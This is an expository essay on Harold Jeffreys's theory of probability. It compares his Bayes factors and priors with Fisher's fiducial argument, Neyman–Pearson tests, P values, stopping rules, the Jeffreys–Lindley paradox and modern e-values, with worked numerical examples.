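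Conditioning can produce longer intervals on average, which is a disadvantage by Neyman's standard. The interval between the observations has an average length of ⅓, and so does the interval that covers the middle half of the possible range for every d. A third rule takes the whole possible range when d is greater than 0.29 and a single point when it is smaller. That rule is also right half the time, but its average length is only 0.24. Welch (1939), in *On Confidence Limits and Sufficiency, with Particular Reference to Parameters of Location*, used problems of this kind to argue that conditioning can make a method less efficient. A frequentist thus has to choose between the best average performance and relevance to the sample at hand, and the definition of probability doesn't settle which matters more. She also has to decide how much of the sample to condition on. If she counts only samples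 identical to her own, the interval covers θ in all of them or in none. This is the same reference class problem as in Margaret's case, applied to samples instead of people.

Fisher came to rely on conditioning in the 1950s. He thought he could justify the fiducial argument by requiring that nobody be able to recognise a relevant subset, and he believed that Student's t met this requirement. Zabell reports that Buehler and Feddersen disproved this belief in 1963. The interval between two observations from a normal distribution covers the mean half the time. They showed that, whatever the true mean and spread, it covers the mean more than half the time among samples in which the absolute value of the sum is at most one and a half times the absolute difference.

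The result is awkward for Jeffreys too. With his 1/σ prior, the probability that the mean lies between the two observations is ½ for every sample. Somebody who bet against him at even odds, only on samples of this kind, would win in the long run. This could not happen if his prior probabilities added up to 1, but they do not, because he spreads them evenly over an infinite range.

### The revival of fiducial methods

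Zabell called fiducial inference Fisher's "one great failure", and it left the mainstream soon after his death in 1962. Statisticians have since returned to it, for example in *A new look at fiducial inference* (2025) and in a 2024 handbook whose title lists it alongside Bayesian and frequentist inference.

The modern versions make the disputed step explicit. If a measurement is x = μ + u, where the error u follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, then μ = x − u. If we keep using the same curve for u after we have seen x, we obtain Fisher's distribution for μ. This assumes that x tells us nothing about the error. Jeffreys's condition explains when this is reasonable. If we know that μ cannot be negative and we observe x = −1, the error must have been −1 or lower, so the original curve for u no longer applies. Solving for the unknown quantities is difficult in complicated models,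 and *Extended Fiducial Inference* (2024) uses neural networks to do it.

Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu developed what they called inferential models, which keep the equation but give up the claim that the result is an ordinary probability distribution. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) reviews a version of the theory that gives each hypothesis a plausibility between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the plausibility of a value of μ is the probability of an error at least as large as the one that value implies. If x = 1, the plausibility of μ = 0 is 0.32. A hypothesis that covers several values is as plausible as the most plausible of them, so "μ is 0 or less" also has a plausibility of 0.32. The support for "μ is greater than 0" is 1 minus that, or 0.68, whereas the fiducial distribution gives the same hypothesis a probability of 0.84.

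These numbers have a guarantee of Neyman's kind. A true hypothesis receives a plausibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5 per cent of samples, so a false one seldom receives strong support. This removes the problem with μ². If the true mean is 0, the fiducial distribution always gives probability 1 to the false hypothesis that μ differs from 0, whereas the support from an inferential model reaches 0.95 in only 5 per cent of samples. However, support does not obey the addition rule. When x = 1, "μ is greater than 0" has a support of 0.68 and its denial has none, which leaves 0.32 assigned to neither.

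Martin and Liu thus accept Jeffreys's demand for a number that expresses how far one set of data supports a hypothesis, and they meet it without a prior. Jeffreys would have objected that these numbers do not add up to 1, so one cannot use them to weigh gains and losses in the usual way when making a decision. He would probably also have asked what a support of 0.68 means for the sample in hand, since the guarantee is about all samples taken together. The theory needs conditioning for the same reason as Neyman's. In the uniform example, the difference between the observations equals the difference between their errors. Once we have the data, we know this difference exactly, and the method has to condition on it before assigning any plausibility. Work on these questions continues in *Inferential Models* (2026) and *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections* (2026).

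## Tests that count results that did not occur

A confidence interval gives a range for an unknown quantity, whereas a significance test assesses one suggested value. In Jeffreys's example, a breeding experiment produced 459 offspring of one type and 137 of the other. A simple Mendelian theory predicts a ratio of 3:1, or about 447 and 149. The breeder wants to know whether the difference of 12 is a reason to doubt the theory.

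He can't settle this by asking how improbable his exact result was, because on the 3:1 theory even a perfect result, 447 and 149, has a probability of only 0.04. In 1900 the statistician Karl Pearson proposed measuring the departure from expectation by a single number and asking how often a departure at least as large would occur. To get this number, chi-squared, one squares each difference, divides by the expected number and adds the results:

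12²/447 + 12²/149 = 0.32 + 0.97 = 1.29.

If the true ratio is 3:1, about 26 per cent of experiments of this size give a chi-squared of 1.29 or more, so the P value is 0.26. Statisticians customarily reject a hypothesis when P is below 0.05 or 0.01, so the breeder keeps the 3:1 ratio. When only one quantity is in question, chi-squared is the square of z, the departure measured in standard errors. Here z is 1.14, and P falls to 0.05 when z reaches 1.96.

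### Larger departures that nobody observed

P is the total probability of all departures at least as large as the observed one. The observed departure usually contributes almost nothing to this total. In section 7.2 of his book, Jeffreys concluded that a person who uses P may reject a true hypothesis because it did not predict "observable results that have not occurred". He thought the absence of larger departures might more reasonably count in favour of the hypothesis.

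The philosopher Deborah Mayo replies in *Sir Harold Jeffreys' (tail area) one-liner* (2015) that nobody rejects a hypothesis because of the larger departures. A result one standard error from expectation is not significant, however large the departure could have been. She adds that counting the larger departures makes rejection harder, because it is not enough for the observed result to be improbable. This is true if the alternative is to go by the probability of the exact result, which Jeffreys himself had ruled out. He instead compared P with the height of the probability curve at the observed value, as a fraction of its height at the peak. P is smaller than this fraction at both 1.96 standard errors (0.05 against 0.147) and three standard errors (0.0027 against 0.011).

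The height is also the ratio of the likelihoods of the suggested value and the value that fits the data best. At 1.96 standard errors, therefore, no other value makes the data more than about seven times as probable as the suggested value does. A reader who takes P = 0.05 to mean odds of twenty to one against the hypothesis overestimates the evidence.

Jeffreys granted that P "fulfils a practical need". Researchers had found that estimated differences of up to about two standard errors tended to shrink as they collected more data, and a limit on the height of the curve would lead to nearly the same decisions as a limit on P. His complaint so far was that nobody had given a good reason for using P.

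Neyman and Egon Pearson, Karl Pearson's son, did offer a reason for counting results that did not occur. They distinguished two mistakes, rejecting a true hypothesis and keeping a false one. The statistician limits the probability of the first mistake, say to 5 per cent. Among the sets of results that meet this limit, she then chooses the one that makes rejection most probable if some stated alternative is true. This probability is the power of the test. For example, if the true mean is half a standard deviation above zero, a 5 per cent test of a zero mean against positive values has a power of 0.47 with ten observations and 0.94 with forty.

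The best set consists of the results that are most probable on the alternative relative to the hypothesis under test. If the alternatives are positive values of a mean, these are the largest observed means, so the set is a tail of the curve. The statistician agrees beforehand to reject the hypothesis if the result falls in this tail, and the tail's probability is her rate of false alarms. That rate necessarily depends on results other than the one observed, so on this account Jeffreys's paradox disappears. However, the argument justifies fixing a limit in advance, not using a particular P value to measure the evidence in one experiment. Lindley (1957) objected in *A Statistical Paradox* that after an observation at z = 1.96 we know that it fell exactly on the edge of the tail, not just somewhere in it. He thought the relevant comparison was between the likelihoods at that point.

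Jeffreys also objected that the power of a test depends on the true value, which is unknown. To find the total risk of keeping a false hypothesis, we need to average over the possible values according to how often they occur, which takes us back to prior probabilities. If there are only two definite hypotheses, he thought people would choose the one with the higher likelihood. Suppose a quantity is either 0 or 3, and a measurement with a standard error of 1 gives 1.6. Testing 0 against larger values gives P = 0.055, and testing 3 against smaller values gives P = 0.08, so at the 5% level we would keep whichever hypothesis we tested first. Yet the data are about 1.35 times as probable on 3 as on 0. Neyman and Pearson could answer that we should test the hypothesis whose wrongful rejection would do more harm. That is sensible advice for someone who has to act, but it doesn't help a scientist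 who only wants to know which value the measurement supports.

### The same tosses under two plans

Because P depends on results that did not occur, it depends on which results were possible. *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (Lindley and Phillips, 1976) gives an example that textbooks still use. Somebody tests the hypothesis that a coin is fair against the alternative that it favours heads, and reports 9 heads and 3 tails. She may have planned to toss the coin twelve times, or to stop at the third tail.

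| Plan | Results at least as extreme | P |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 12 times | 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads | 299/4,096 = 0.073 |
| Stop at the third tail | 9 or more heads before the third tail | 67/2,048 = 0.033 |

With a limit of 5 per cent, she keeps the hypothesis under the first plan and rejects it under the second. Yet any order of 9 heads and 3 tails that both plans allow has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under each, where θ is the chance of heads. *The likelihood principle*, a section of an online textbook, gives the likelihoods as 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the second. The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders, and there are fewer under the second plan because the last toss must be a tail. Since the first likelihood is four times the second for every θ, the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of θ is the same under both plans.

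Jeffreys's test for this problem compares a fair coin with one whose probability of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. His Bayes factor, K, is the probability of the data on the first hypothesis divided by their probability on the second. With twelve planned tosses, the probability of 9 heads is 220/4,096 for a fair coin and 1/13 on the alternative, which makes all thirteen possible numbers of heads equally probable. K is therefore about 0.70. If the experimenter instead tosses until the third tail, both probabilities are a quarter as large, so K is unchanged. Under either plan, the data slightly favour a biased coin.

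A frequentist can answer that the plan matters because some plans make misleading results easy to get. Someone who tests a true hypothesis at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches of data has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one significant result. With a hundred batches, the chance is about 37 per cent, and someone who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to get a significant result eventually. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo describes a dinner at which the guests laugh at the idea that an experimenter's intentions could alter her results. The experimenter had kept sampling until, at the 169th trial, her result was 1.96 standard deviations from the hypothesis. Mayo didn't laugh, because an experimenter who samples until her result is significant will often reject true hypotheses.

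Bayesians reply that this experimenter has not found evidence against the hypothesis. If the alternative is a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as one observation, K is about 1.9 at z = 1.96 after 169 observations, which slightly favours the hypothesis. Lindley pointed out that the experimenter will usually reach significance early if the hypothesis is false, when z = 1.96 is evidence against it, and late if the hypothesis is true, when z = 1.96 is not. He concluded that a Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule will not go wrong on average.

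This defence depends on giving the suggested value a prior probability of its own. When Jeffreys only wants to estimate a mean, he instead spreads the prior evenly over all values. The sampler can then continue until Jeffreys must assign a probability of 97.5 per cent to the mean being above zero, or to its being below zero, even if it is exactly zero. He would say that anyone who thinks the mean may be exactly zero should have said so in the prior. That is a good answer, but it makes his conclusion depend on whether somebody thought of zero beforehand.

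### Birnbaum's proof

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood. Bayesians accept this for data from a given experiment, although Lindley criticised Jeffreys for a rule that makes some priors depend on the sampling plan. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum tried to show that frequentists must accept it too, by deriving it from two principles that many of them already held. The first, sufficiency, is that two results of an experiment are equivalent evidence if their likelihoods are proportional. The second, conditionality, is that if a random choice decides which of two experiments to conduct, the evidence comes only from the one conducted.

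The coin example illustrates the proof. Suppose a fair draw decides between the twelve-toss plan and the plan to stop at the third tail, and treat the draw and the tosses as one experiment. In that experiment, getting 9 heads and 3 tails under the first plan and getting them under the second have proportional likelihoods, so the two outcomes are equivalent by sufficiency. By conditionality, each is equivalent to the same result in an experiment that used its plan from the start. The two original results are therefore equivalent, although their P values are 0.073 and 0.033.

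Mayo objected in 2014 that the steps of the proof do not combine. A frequentist who merges the two results has to calculate P for the large experiment, and gets the average, about 0.053, for both. If she follows conditionality, she uses the plan that the draw selected and gets 0.073 or 0.033. Each calculation is legitimate, but she can't use both for the same result. Greg Gandenberger offered a different proof in 2014, according to *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015), which also suggests that the existence of a proof may be a side issue, since one can adopt the principle as an axiom.

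For Jeffreys the likelihood principle follows from Bayes's rule, so he does not need Birnbaum's proof, and a frequentist who rejects the principle is not inconsistent. She still has to explain why two people with identical records of twelve tosses should report different evidence because they used different stopping rules. Kubiak (2014), in *A Frequentist Solution to Lindley & Phillips' Stopping Rule Problem*, uses a study of the sex ratio of koalas to look for physical grounds for choosing the more appropriate model. If such grounds exist, the choice need not depend on the experimenter's private intentions.

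### Support for a hypothesis and alternatives to it

The breeder's P of 0.26 means that the data do not count heavily against the 3:1 ratio, but it does not show how strongly they support it. Jeffreys's K can do this. If the alternative spreads the true proportion evenly between 0 and 1, then for n offspring and a predicted proportion p,

K ≈ √(n / 2πp(1 − p)) × e^(−χ²/2) = 22.5 × 0.525 ≈ 12.

Starting from equal odds, the breeder would now give the 3:1 ratio a probability of about 92 per cent. Jeffreys argued that geneticists behave this way. If asked to predict the next 1,000 offspring, they would expect 750 of the more common type. A person who refused to call the simple ratio true or probable would have to use the observed proportion, 459/596, and expect 770.

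A frequentist could reply that she too would use 750, because she has kept the hypothesis, and that the figure of 12 to 1 depends partly on the alternative chosen. Few geneticists who doubted the 3:1 ratio would think a true proportion of 5 per cent as likely as one of 70 per cent. If the alternative covers only proportions from 65 to 85 per cent, K falls to about 2.4.

Jeffreys also questioned whether it is any use to reject a hypothesis before one has another to replace it. His example was the law of gravitation. In Newton's lifetime, observers knew of irregularities in the motions of Jupiter and Saturn, which displace Saturn by up to about 0.8 of a degree, but nobody could explain them until Laplace did a century later. Even after Einstein, neither his theory nor Newton's explained some small motions of the Moon and Venus. Jeffreys claimed that on any date in the law's history a modern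 significance test "would have rejected all laws and left us with no law", and yet the law led to improvement for centuries. He thought that scientists should ask whether some stated alternative would predict future data better.

The example is a little unfair to the tests. Laplace explained the motions of Jupiter and Saturn using Newton's own law, so a test would have correctly rejected the combination of the law and an incomplete calculation. Fisher regarded a significant result as a reason to investigate, not as a sufficient reason to abandon a theory. The example does count against anyone who discards a theory merely because P < 0.05. It counts less against Neyman and Pearson, because they always specified alternatives. Jeffreys acknowledged that this resembled his own principle.

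### Why a fixed limit fails in large samples

In section 7.5 Jeffreys considered which rule makes the fewest mistakes in total, assuming that the suggested value is true in half of all problems and that in the rest the true values are spread out in some way. The rule rejects the suggested value whenever the estimate is farther from it than some limit. Moving the limit outwards a little keeps some true hypotheses that would have been rejected, but also some false ones. The total number of mistakes is smallest where these two effects balance, which is where an estimate exactly at the limit is equally likely to have come from either group of problems. At that point K = 1.

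The table shows where this limit lies for the mean of n observations when the alternative is a normal curve with the same standard deviation as a single observation, σ. In that case

K = √(1 + n) × e^(−z²n / 2(n + 1)).

| Observations | Observed mean at z = 1.96 | K at z = 1.96 | z at which K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62σ | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.196σ | 1.5 | 2.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196σ | 15 | 3.04 |

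The same z, and so the same P of 0.05, is weak evidence against the hypothesis with ten observations and fairly strong evidence for it with 10,000. In the large sample, the observed mean is only a fiftieth of σ from zero. An estimate that close would occur often if the true mean were zero, but seldom under the alternative, which spreads the possible true means over several σ.

With few observations, a fixed limit leads to only slightly more mistakes than the rule based on K. In 1,000 tests of true hypotheses and 1,000 of false ones, with ten observations in each, the 5 per cent rule makes about 496 mistakes and the rule based on K makes 480. With 10,000 observations in each, the numbers are 66 and 27. Most of the extra mistakes are rejections of true hypotheses, which the 5 per cent rule produces at the same rate however much data there is.

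This conflict is called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Lindley brought it to prominence in 1957, but according to Wagenmakers and Ly (2022), in *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*, Jeffreys had derived and explained it in the 1930s. They state that for any significance level and any smooth prior, one can construct data that will lead a frequentist to reject the hypothesis and a Bayesian to accept it.

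*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) replies that z cannot stay fixed as observations accumulate. If the hypothesis is true, z fluctuates, and if it is false, z eventually grows in proportion to the square root of n. This is correct, so an experimenter who keeps collecting data will not remain in the conflict for ever. But it does not help a reader compare a small study with a large one when both report P = 0.05.

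Lindley acknowledged that Neyman and Pearson's theory does not require the same limit for every sample size. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) defends both approaches by pointing out that a frequentist who wants both kinds of mistake to become rarer as data accumulate has to lower the limit on P. Jeffreys's argument therefore counts more against the custom of always using 5 per cent than against the theory.

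Mayo's notion of severity offers another way to distinguish the two studies. Data support a claim severely only if the test would probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. When z is 1.96, the claim that the true mean is greater than 0.05σ has a severity of 0.96 with ten observations and 0.001 with 10,000, so equal P values support very different claims about the size of an effect. Jeffreys would get the same numbers as posterior probabilities from an evenly spread prior. He himself said that tail areas are appropriate in estimation, provided the possibility that the difference is exactly zero is not being considered. When it is, severity does not resolve the conflict, because the claim that the mean is greater than zero has a severity of 0.975 in both studies.

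### How much depends on the prior

A weakness of Jeffreys's method is that K depends on the width chosen for the alternative. With 100 observations and z = 1.96, K is 15 if the width is 10σ, 1.5 if it is σ, and 0.54 if it is a tenth of σ. Three scientists with the same data could thus report evidence for the hypothesis, almost no evidence, and weak evidence against it. The physicist Robert Cousins discusses the cause, which statisticians call the Ockham factor, in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013). The factor is the ratio of the standard error to the width of the alternative, and it penalises a hypothesis that would have allowed almost any result.

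Jeffreys (1935) had already met this problem in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, when testing whether two ways of measuring a quantity differ systematically. He spread the prior probability of the difference evenly over a range from −m to m, and the answer depended on m. If m is infinite, no number of observations can establish a difference. He was reassured that the number of standard errors (z) needed for significance depends on m only through its logarithm, and so changes slowly. But the evidence at a given z changes in direct proportion to m.

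By 1948 he had chosen a standard alternative for the mean of normal observations, which had to satisfy two conditions. A single observation should leave K at 1, since we cannot tell whether it differs from zero because of error or because the mean is not zero. If two or more observations agree exactly on a value other than zero, K should be 0. The normal curve fails the second condition. The simplest curve that meets both is the Cauchy curve, which has a central peak like the normal but much thicker tails. At z = 1.96, a Cauchy curve of width σ gives K of about 1.9 for 100 observations and 18 for 10,000, close to the values in the table. The two conditions are reasonable, but they don't determine the width. Jeffreys based it on his judgement that systematic errors in physics are usually comparable with the error of one observation. He noted that in modern astronomy the effects sought were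 often only a tenth as large.

That exception also limits his conclusion about fixed limits. If experimenters take large samples because they expect small effects, the true values in their problems cluster closer to zero as n grows, and the best limit need not move outwards. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs a prior that expresses complete indifference to the sample size, so that K depends only on z. Such a prior is more suitable when a researcher chose the sample size to match the expected effect than when an instrument happens to deliver 10,000 readings.

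Other Bayesians question whether the suggested value should have its own prior probability. Lindley defended this for cases where the value is special, as one half is in Haldane's problem of the two genes, but he allowed that researchers may more often want to know whether a treatment has little or no effect. Senn (2015), in *Double Jeopardy?*, observes that much Bayesian work does not use the concentrated prior, including an influential paper on clinical trials that considers four smooth priors. Jeffreys needed the concentrated prior because no amount of data could make an exact law probable without it.

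Jeffreys expected few conflicts with Fisher's tests in practice. He had applied his own tests to many problems that Fisher had also worked out, and wrote that he had "not yet found a disagreement in the actual decisions reached". He found that statisticians spoke of the 5 per cent limit much as he spoke of K = 0.32, and of the 1 per cent limit much as he spoke of K = 0.1, and that the corresponding limits lie close together for moderate samples. For very large samples, he advised that if P is below 0.01 but K is above 1, one should suspect that the errors are not independent, because such a result is improbable on either hypothesis.

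### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

Since about 2019 statisticians have developed a measure of evidence, the e-value, that keeps Neyman's guarantee without requiring a fixed plan. An e-value is calculated from the data, is never negative, and has an average of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The probability of an e-value of 20 or more is therefore at most 1/20 if the hypothesis is true, because otherwise those cases alone would raise the average above 1. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) interprets the e-value as the wealth of a person who bets against the hypothesis, as Skeptic does in Shafer and Vovk's game.

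Take the coin again. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on heads at even odds, staking half her money each time. Each head multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5, so if the coin is fair her expected wealth never changes. After 9 heads and 3 tails she has

1.5⁹ × 0.5³ = £4.80.

The e-value is 4.8 whether she planned twelve tosses or meant to stop at the third tail. If the coin is fair, the probability that her wealth ever reaches £20 is at most 5 per cent, so she can check her wealth after every toss and stop whenever she likes. A second laboratory can also decide to join because the first result looked promising. If it too gets 9 heads and 3 tails, the e-values multiply to 23, which exceeds the 20 needed to reject fairness at the 5 per cent level.

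*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) reports a simulation in which two groups had the same success rate of 10 per cent and were tested for a difference after each new pair of observations, up to 1,000 pairs. The proportion of false rejections rose quickly as pairs were added when the test was Fisher's exact test, a standard way of getting P for such data, but stayed bounded with e-values.

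The gambler's wealth is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the tosses if the chance of heads is 0.75 divided by their probability if it is 0.5. An average of such ratios over many possible chances is a Bayes factor. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) states that every Bayes factor against a simple hypothesis, one that fixes the probability of every result, is an e-value. So the inverse of Jeffreys's K for the coin, 1.43, is an e-value. If a fair coin is tossed indefinitely, the probability that K ever falls to 1/20 or lower is at most 5 per cent. His test therefore has a frequentist guarantee that he did not claim for it and that P lacks.

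Most Bayes factors lose this property when the hypothesis does not specify every parameter, such as the standard deviation. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, notes that the property survives with certain priors. The 1/σ prior that Jeffreys used for an unknown standard deviation is one of them. A prior that depends on the planned sample size causes trouble even for a Bayesian. As *Safe Testing* (2019) explains, if an experiment with such a prior stops early, neither the prior for the planned size nor the one for the actual size is correct.

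E-values meet several of Jeffreys's complaints. The gambler must choose an alternative, and for a simple hypothesis the result depends on the probability of what happened, not on that of larger departures. But e-values still depend on a choice that resembles a prior. Had the gambler staked nine-tenths of her money each time, her £1 would have shrunk to about 32p on the same tosses. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also warns that an e-value of 20 is a threshold for rejection, not the evidential equivalent of P = 0.05.

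*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) cites a comparison of methods for trials with two groups of patients. Methods with a few interim analyses planned in advance had the greatest power, and e-values, which allow a trial to stop at any time, had moderately less. An organiser who can keep to a timetable may therefore prefer the older frequentist methods, while e-values suit those who can't say in advance when they will stop.

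## Degree of reasonable belief and the problem of prior probabilities

Every probability that Jeffreys gives to a hypothesis depends on a prior probability, and critics have usually attacked his theory on this point. He claimed that people with the same data should arrive at the same probabilities. For that to be true, his theory has to supply a definite prior even to someone who knows nothing about the quantity in question.

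### A relation that needs no definition

Jeffreys left probability undefined and started from the relation "given p, q is more probable than r", which he thought everybody already understood. He compared probability with colour. Physicists have found that red light has certain wavelengths, but if they defined red by wavelength, nobody could call a thing red without first using a spectroscope.

Two conventions turn the relation into numbers. A more probable proposition gets a larger number, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their numbers. If exactly one of a hundred equally probable propositions is true, each gets 1/100, and we can measure other probabilities against such cases. Suppose a farmer thinks rain tomorrow is more probable than drawing a white ball from a bag with 60 white balls in 100, but less probable than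 drawing one from a bag with 61. His probability of rain lies between 0.60 and 0.61, and he can narrow the range by imagining bags with more balls.

This requires the farmer always to have an answer. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes also treated probability as a logical relation between a proposition and evidence, but he held that some probabilities cannot be compared. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not. Jeffreys's first axiom rules this out. American writers had described Jeffreys as a follower of Keynes, but he pointed out in his preface that his first papers with Wrinch came before Keynes's book. He traced the resemblance to the lectures of the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson, which Keynes, Broad and Wrinch had all attended, and added that Keynes later withdrew the claim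 that some probabilities cannot be compared.

Jeffreys defended his axiom by arguing that people who disagree about which of two propositions is more probable still agree that the question is meaningful. Keynes could have accepted this, since a meaningful question need not have an answer in every case.

Jeffreys gave three explanations for why people assign different probabilities to the same proposition. They may have different information, in which case they are wasting their time until they share it. One of them may have made a mistake, as people do in mathematics. Or one may believe what he wants to believe. Jeffreys therefore rejected the complaint that probabilities are subjective because people disagree about them. Two people who share their data and follow the same rules will agree. For this to hold, the rules must include one for choosing a prior.

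### How to express ignorance

The obvious rule of treating all possible values alike has no unique meaning. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse probability*, used the example of men who run 100 yards. Anyone who knows the distribution of their times can calculate the distribution of their speeds, but the two distributions have different shapes, and their averages do not correspond. If one man takes 10 seconds and another takes 20, their average time is 15 seconds. Their speeds are 10 and 5 yards a second, and a man running at the average speed of 7.5 would take 13.3 seconds.

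With real runners this causes no problem, because the times determine the speeds. But suppose we know only that a runner takes between 10 and 20 seconds, and want the probability that he takes less than 15.

| Prior | Probability of less than 15 seconds |
|---|---|
| Even over times | 0.50 |
| Even over speeds | 0.67 |
| Proportional to 1/time | 0.58 |
| Proportional to 1/speed | 0.58 |

Someone who knows nothing about the time also knows nothing about the speed, so there is no reason to prefer the first line to the second. Jeffreys had raised the same difficulty, using a square tile, against those who define probability by a measure.

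Jeffreys thought the difficulty came from a needless restriction. Bayes and Laplace had spread the prior evenly in their own problems, and later writers assumed that anyone using inverse probability must always do the same. He compared this to thinking that an oven that has once cooked roast beef can never cook anything else. For a quantity v that can have any positive value, he made the prior proportional to 1/v, which spreads it evenly over the logarithm of v. If v is a time and u the corresponding speed, then v × u is constant, so a small proportional change in one is an equal proportional change in the other. The 1/v rule therefore gives the same result for both, as the last two lines of the table show, and it also works for every other power of v.

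He had a second argument for the rule. If we spread the prior for a standard deviation σ evenly from 0 to infinity, any finite range has a negligible share of the total, so σ is practically certain to be larger than any value we name. If we instead make the prior proportional to a power of σ lower than −1, σ is practically certain to be smaller than any value we name. Jeffreys argued that a person who knows nothing about σ should accept neither conclusion, and only the power −1 avoids both.

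He kept the even spread for a quantity that can have any value, positive or negative. The hard case is a proportion x, which must lie between 0 and 1. The ratio x/(1 − x) can have any positive value, and applying the 1/v rule to it gives a prior for x proportional to 1/[x(1 − x)], which Haldane had suggested. Jeffreys pointed out that other transformations would give other priors, and that under Haldane's, someone who looked at a few members of a population and found them all alike would, absurdly, have to conclude with probability 1 that all the others were like them.

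The even spread errs in the opposite direction, as Broad had shown with his result about general laws. Jeffreys corrected it by giving a separate prior probability k to each extreme, "all" and "none", and spreading the rest over the values between. If n members of a population of N all have a property, the odds that the whole population has it are

(n + 1) × k/(1 − 2k) × (N − 1)/(N − n).

For the million apple trees, of which someone has checked a thousand, k = 1/4 gives odds of about 500 to 1 that all of them bear apples, while the even spread gives about 1 to 1,000. Jeffreys was not sure of the best value for k, but k = 1/10 still gives odds of about 125 to 1, so the choice of k matters much less than the decision to give the law some probability of its own.

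### The exchange with Fisher

Jeffreys published the 1/σ rule for errors of measurement in 1932. Suppose a scientist has made two measurements of a quantity and knows neither its true value nor the precision of her instrument. Any of three measurements is equally likely to be the middle one, so the probability that her next measurement will lie between the first two seems to be 1/3. Jeffreys held that it must be 1/3 whatever the gap between the first two, because she has no basis for calling the gap large or small. He concluded that the prior for σ must be proportional to 1/σ. With that prior and a uniform prior for the true value, the probability is exactly 1/3 for every gap. With a prior for σ proportional to 1/σ², it is 1/2.

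Fisher (1933) replied that Jeffreys was claiming to have resolved, in one case, the basic difficulty of all inverse probability. He granted that the third measurement lies between the first two in one in three of all sets of three, but denied that this holds among sets where the first two differ by a given amount. If σ is 1, the third lies between them in about 3 per cent of cases when they differ by 0.1, and in about 78 per cent when they differ by 3.

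These figures are correct, but they depend on knowing σ. The scientist's only evidence about σ is the gap itself, so she cannot tell whether the gap is 0.1σ or 3σ. Fisher took the prior to describe how often each value of σ occurs among the populations she might have sampled. On that reading he was right to object, because the 1/σ prior adds up to infinity and no real collection of instruments could have that distribution. If the prior has to be a frequency, Jeffreys's argument proves that there is no such prior.

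Jeffreys answered that by "probability" he meant probability and not frequency. He thought he and Fisher accepted each other's mathematics, given the assumptions, but he found no common ground on the data or on the meaning of the conclusions. Fisher's last contribution was the 1934 paper *Probability, Likelihood and Quantity of Information in the Logic of Uncertain Inference*.

In his book Jeffreys used an example to distinguish a prior that is a known frequency from one that is not. Suppose somebody fills 10,001 boxes with 10,000 balls each, so that one box has no white balls, the next has one, and so on up to 10,000. We pick a box at random, draw 30 balls and find that 20 are white. Now suppose somebody fills the boxes at random from one enormous collection of balls about which we know nothing, and we again draw 20 white balls in 30. In both situations Laplace's uniform prior applies to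 the chosen box, and the next ball has a probability of 21/32 of being white. But the prior is a known frequency only in the first situation, because somebody arranged the boxes that way, while in the second it expresses ignorance.

The difference appears when we draw from another box. If somebody arranged the boxes, our sample is almost no evidence about the others, and the probability of white is slightly under 1/2. If all the balls came from one collection, the sample is evidence about that collection, and the probability is again 21/32. Jeffreys thought the second situation was much more like the ones scientists meet. He looked for the origin of the belief that a prior must rest on a known frequency, and found it almost entirely in the writings of people who opposed priors. Karl Pearson was a doubtful exception, since he sometimes wrote that nobody could use the even spread without previous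 instances to justify it. Jeffreys objected that the theory could then never have a first application.

By 1948 Jeffreys thought the dispute no longer needed attention, and called it "full of misunderstandings on both sides". Fisher had mistaken the prior for a known frequency. Jeffreys had thought Fisher was attacking Student's rule for small samples, which Jeffreys himself had extended, and he regretted not having read Student's papers at the time. The exchange seems to have been productive for Jeffreys. According to Aldrich's *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys* (2005), he had only begun to rework the theory of errors on the basis of his theory of probability before the exchange. He published *Theory of Probability* after it.

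In practice the two men's results often agreed, as they did for Darwin's plants. *Inverse probability and sufficient statistics* observes that such agreement usually occurs when there are sufficient statistics. These are a few quantities, such as the mean and standard deviation of a normal sample, that contain all the information in the data about the unknowns.

### The invariance rule

The 1/v rule gives equivalent priors for an unknown and its powers, but a scientist may describe the unknown in other ways. In 1946 Jeffreys published a general rule that gives equivalent priors however the unknown is described.

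He began with the difference between two laws instead of the difference between two numbers. Let p(x | θ) be the probability of a result x when the unknown has the value θ. To compare the laws for θ and θ′, Jeffreys used the quantity

J = Σ [p(x | θ′) − p(x | θ)] × log[p(x | θ′) / p(x | θ)],

added up over all possible results. J is zero when the laws agree, and it grows as it becomes easier to tell them apart by observation. It involves only the probabilities of the results, so it does not matter whether we label a law by a time or by a speed. When θ′ = θ + δ and δ is small,

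J ≈ I(θ) × δ²,

where I(θ) is the average value of (d log p/dθ)². Statisticians call I(θ) the Fisher information, because Fisher had used it to measure how precisely an experiment can determine θ. The square root of J is therefore a kind of distance between neighbouring laws, and Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to √I(θ), so that equal distances get equal probabilities.

For a single toss of a coin with a chance θ of heads, I(θ) is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and the prior is

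1 / (π√[θ(1 − θ)]).

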